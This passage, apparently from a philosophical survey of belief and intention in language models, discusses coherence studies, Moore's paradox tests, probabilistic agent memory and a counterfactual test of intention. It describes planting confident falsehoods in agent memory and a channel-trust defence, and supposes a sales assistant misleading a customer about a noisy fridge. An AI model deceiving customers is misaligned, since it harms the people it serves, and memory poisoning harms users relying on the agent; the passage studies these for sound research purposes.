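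Slocum's study and Smolin and Wilder's measure beliefs of different durations, so Slocum's finding about prompts need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's evidence that text in the conversation changes what a model believes. A claim in the prompt may guide every decision a model makes in one conversation, and so count as a belief on Smolin and Wilder's test, but the model may still abandon it when a user challenges it.

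Studies also conflict about coherence. Smolin and Wilder call the best models highly coherent, but Dies and colleagues find that at most 0.21% of the pairs they measured satisfy the laws of probability exactly. Smolin and Wilder compare different answers about one claim, while Dies and colleagues compare probabilities for different claims and apply an all-or-nothing standard. The gap is smaller under a less strict standard, because each probability typically needs to change by only about 1.5 to 6 percentage points to make a pair coherent. The studies also test different models, with only Llama 3.1 70B in common.

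### Moore's paradox in language models

An agent whose beliefs follow the logic KD45 cannot believe "It is raining and I do not believe it", so how a system responds to such sentences might show what it understands about belief. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen 3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, along with Claude Haiku 5.5. In one example, a woman called Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model judges whether this makes sense.

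Almost all the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference in most cases. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 with extended reasoning. This is the right reaction, because someone who reads a sentence aloud does not present herself as believing it.

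Zheng and colleagues then looked for the source of these judgements. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in 12 situations, and how likely each situation was given what she had said. The two sets of ratings should agree. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but does not believe it. Most of the models rated her as likely to say it was unsafe and unlikely to say the Moore sentence. Yet when given the Moore sentence, many of the same models treated this situation as a possible explanation for it.

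With extended reasoning, the models made this mistake in 27% to 58% of the situations they should have excluded, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without it. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin must believe. They add that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger models may behave differently.

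A superficialist can accept a recalled rule if it produces the right behaviour everywhere, but here the pattern breaks when the model switches from predicting Robin to interpreting her. The experiment doesn't settle what the models themselves believe, however, since a model could judge Robin perfectly and still have contradictory beliefs, or no beliefs, about itself.

### Memories that store probabilities

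Many AI agents that use language models to carry out tasks over many sessions keep notes outside the network. Engineers can read these notes and decide how they change, so this part of the agent is a belief store. A note usually records a single conclusion, which can mislead the agent. In an example from *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an online service times out and the agent notes that the service has failed. The agent avoids it from then on, so the agent never discovers that the service was only overloaded.

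Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with its own probability. Supporting evidence of strength *d* changes a probability *p* as follows:

**new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)**

BeliefMem caps the probability of a conclusion at 0.99. Starting from 0.7, two pieces of evidence, each of strength 0.5, raise the probability to 0.85 and then to 0.925. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the probability drops to 0.25 and the system archives the old value. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem averaged 42.4 points with GPT-4o-mini. The best competing system scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, though its developers had reported 41.0.

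*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* (Singh, 2026) presents Nous, a system that follows probability theory more closely. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer, Nous stores probabilities for the possible values that add up to 1, and updates them by Bayes' rule. On 385 LoCoMo questions, replacing this calculation with a rule that keeps the newest value made almost no difference (36.3 points against 36.8), because the conversations seldom contain conflicting evidence of uneven quality.

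The calculation did help once Nous estimated each statement's reliability from how confidently the speaker phrased it. In constructed scenarios with contradictory statements, Nous then found the current value 100% of the time, compared with 67% for keeping the newest statement and 90% for a language model that reread everything. These figures exclude the scenarios in which the confident speaker was wrong, where Nous scored zero.

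An attacker can exploit this by phrasing lies confidently, so Singh also limits trust according to the channel a statement arrives through. Even 50 planted falsehoods from a low-trust channel then failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted reports. To see why, suppose the memory assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Mira works in the basement" and 0.1 to "Mira works on the fifth floor". A report of the fifth floor with reliability 0.95 raises the fifth-floor probability from 0.1 to 0.68. A report with reliability 0.25 lowers it to 0.04 because, with only two options, a report from a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the other option.

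This defeats large numbers of lies, but it also affects honest speakers. Nous gave hedged statements a reliability of about 0.25, so "I think she may be on the fifth floor now" would make the fifth floor less likely. When true corrections arrived through a low-trust channel, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

Neither system implements AGM, but we can compare them with what it demands:

| AGM demand | BeliefMem | Nous |
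| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept new information (Success) | Largely. A new conclusion enters at 0.7 or more, and its rivals fall to 0.25. | Only if the source is reliable enough. |
| Avoid contradictions (Consistency) | Not enforced. The values of rival conclusions need not add up to 1. | Within each attribute, but not between attributes. |
| Keep what the evidence does not contradict (Vacuity) | Yes, though old entries become harder to retrieve. | Not always. Beliefs fade if nothing confirms them. |
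| Ignore differences in wording (Extensionality) | Not guaranteed, since a language model extracts the conclusions. | No. Hesitant wording lowers reliability. |
| Believe the consequences (Closure) | no | no |

BeliefMem shares a fault that Almeida and Casals find in AGM: new information overrides even the firmest beliefs. In BeliefMem, a conclusion that many observations have raised to 0.99 falls to 0.25 after a single contrary one. Nous avoids this by giving up Success, the AGM postulate that new information is always accepted, as do theories of revision in which an agent may reject what she hears. The fading of beliefs in Nous makes sense if the world may have changed since the last report, a possibility that AGM does not model.

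The lack of closure is a practical problem. If Mira moves to another city, a memory that changes only her address will still list her old train. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) proposes a memory with links that record which entries depend on which. Such links capture the kind of difference between Bob, who inferred one belief from another, and Abe, who held the two separately. Park's *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (2026) applies formal belief revision to a memory that keeps old versions of its entries.

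An explicit entry in an agent's memory is not necessarily a belief. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour. If the memory contains "The service is only overloaded, 0.9" but the language model never retrieves the entry, or retrieves it and ignores it, the entry fails Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

### Intending an outcome or only foreseeing it

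The delivery robot foresaw that its battery would run down but did not intend it to. In 2024, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of intention that draws the same distinction for trained systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have been at least as willing to do something else had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Suppose that delivering the medicine is worth 10 points to the robot, a drained battery costs it 2, and staying in the pharmacy is worth 0. We then compare driving with staying under various guarantees:

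| Guaranteed even if the robot stays | Value of driving | Value of staying | Does it drive? | Did it intend this outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 8 | 0 | yes | |
| The medicine reaches the ward. | 8 | 10 | no | yes |
| The medicine goes through the ward door. | 8 | 10 | no | yes |
| The battery runs down. | 8 | −2 | yes | no |

The third row shows the correct result for a means. Getting the medicine through the door is enough to get it to the ward, so the robot has no further reason to drive. Rao and Georgeff's logic could not distinguish a necessary means from a side effect. Cano Córdoba's test needed a real situation where either the side effect or the result occurred without the other, while the counterfactual definition needs only a model of what depends on what.

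An agent may have more than one sufficient reason. If the robot also carries linen worth 10 points, driving is worth 18, and guaranteeing the medicine alone would not make it stay. We then have to guarantee both outcomes, which makes staying worth 20. The definition allows a set of several outcomes as long as none is superfluous, so the battery still does not count.

We could calculate these values because we gave them to the robot. With a language model, we have to observe its choices instead. We also have to get it to believe the guarantee, so a test of intention depends on a test of belief.

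Suppose a language model working as a sales assistant tells a customer that a noisy fridge is quiet. If its other answers and choices indicate that it believes this, it is mistaken and does not intend to deceive. If they indicate that it believes the fridge is noisy, we can repeat the test with a customer who is already convinced that the fridge is quiet. If the assistant then stops making the claim, this is evidence that it was trying to convince the first customer. If it still makes the claim, it may be repeating a habit from training on sales talk, with the customer's false belief as a side effect.

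Persistence, one of the roles Bratman gave intentions, suggests another test. If the customer doubts the claim and the assistant finds a new way to convince him, that is evidence that it intends to mislead him. If the assistant avoids misleading him whenever it can do so without hurting the sale, that is evidence against such an intention. The assistant's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, since the models in Freedman and Toni's study often named the wrong attribute.

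### A predictor or an internal state

On one view, even if a model passes every behavioural test, attributing beliefs to it is only a convenient way to predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to a rival's designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This described the program's play well, but no part of the program represented such a rule. Similarly, one can use the single number in Smolin and Wilder's method without supposing that the network contains it. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

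Interpretationists agree about the method but draw a stronger conclusion, because they think belief consists in being predictable in this way. Their best argument is that we attribute beliefs to other people without examining their brains. The risk calculator is the obvious difficulty for this view. Chalmers has suggested the term "quasi-beliefs" for cases where a system behaves as if it had beliefs, which leaves open whether it really has them.

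On the opposing view, a belief is an internal state that represents something and helps cause the system's behaviour. Supporters can argue that a single such state is the simplest explanation of why sixteen answers about one patient fit together. Evidence from probes gives this some support, but a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and the network may not use that information.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by locating the activity that a probe reads as "This patient has kidney disease", altering it, and repeating Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts. If the reported probability, the bets and the decision to test all shifted, the case for an internal belief would be strong. If nothing changed, the probe would have found information that the network doesn't use. If the reported probability changed but the bets did not, the network would resemble David Lewis with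 his two incompatible maps of Princeton, and each kind of question would need its own set of belief worlds.
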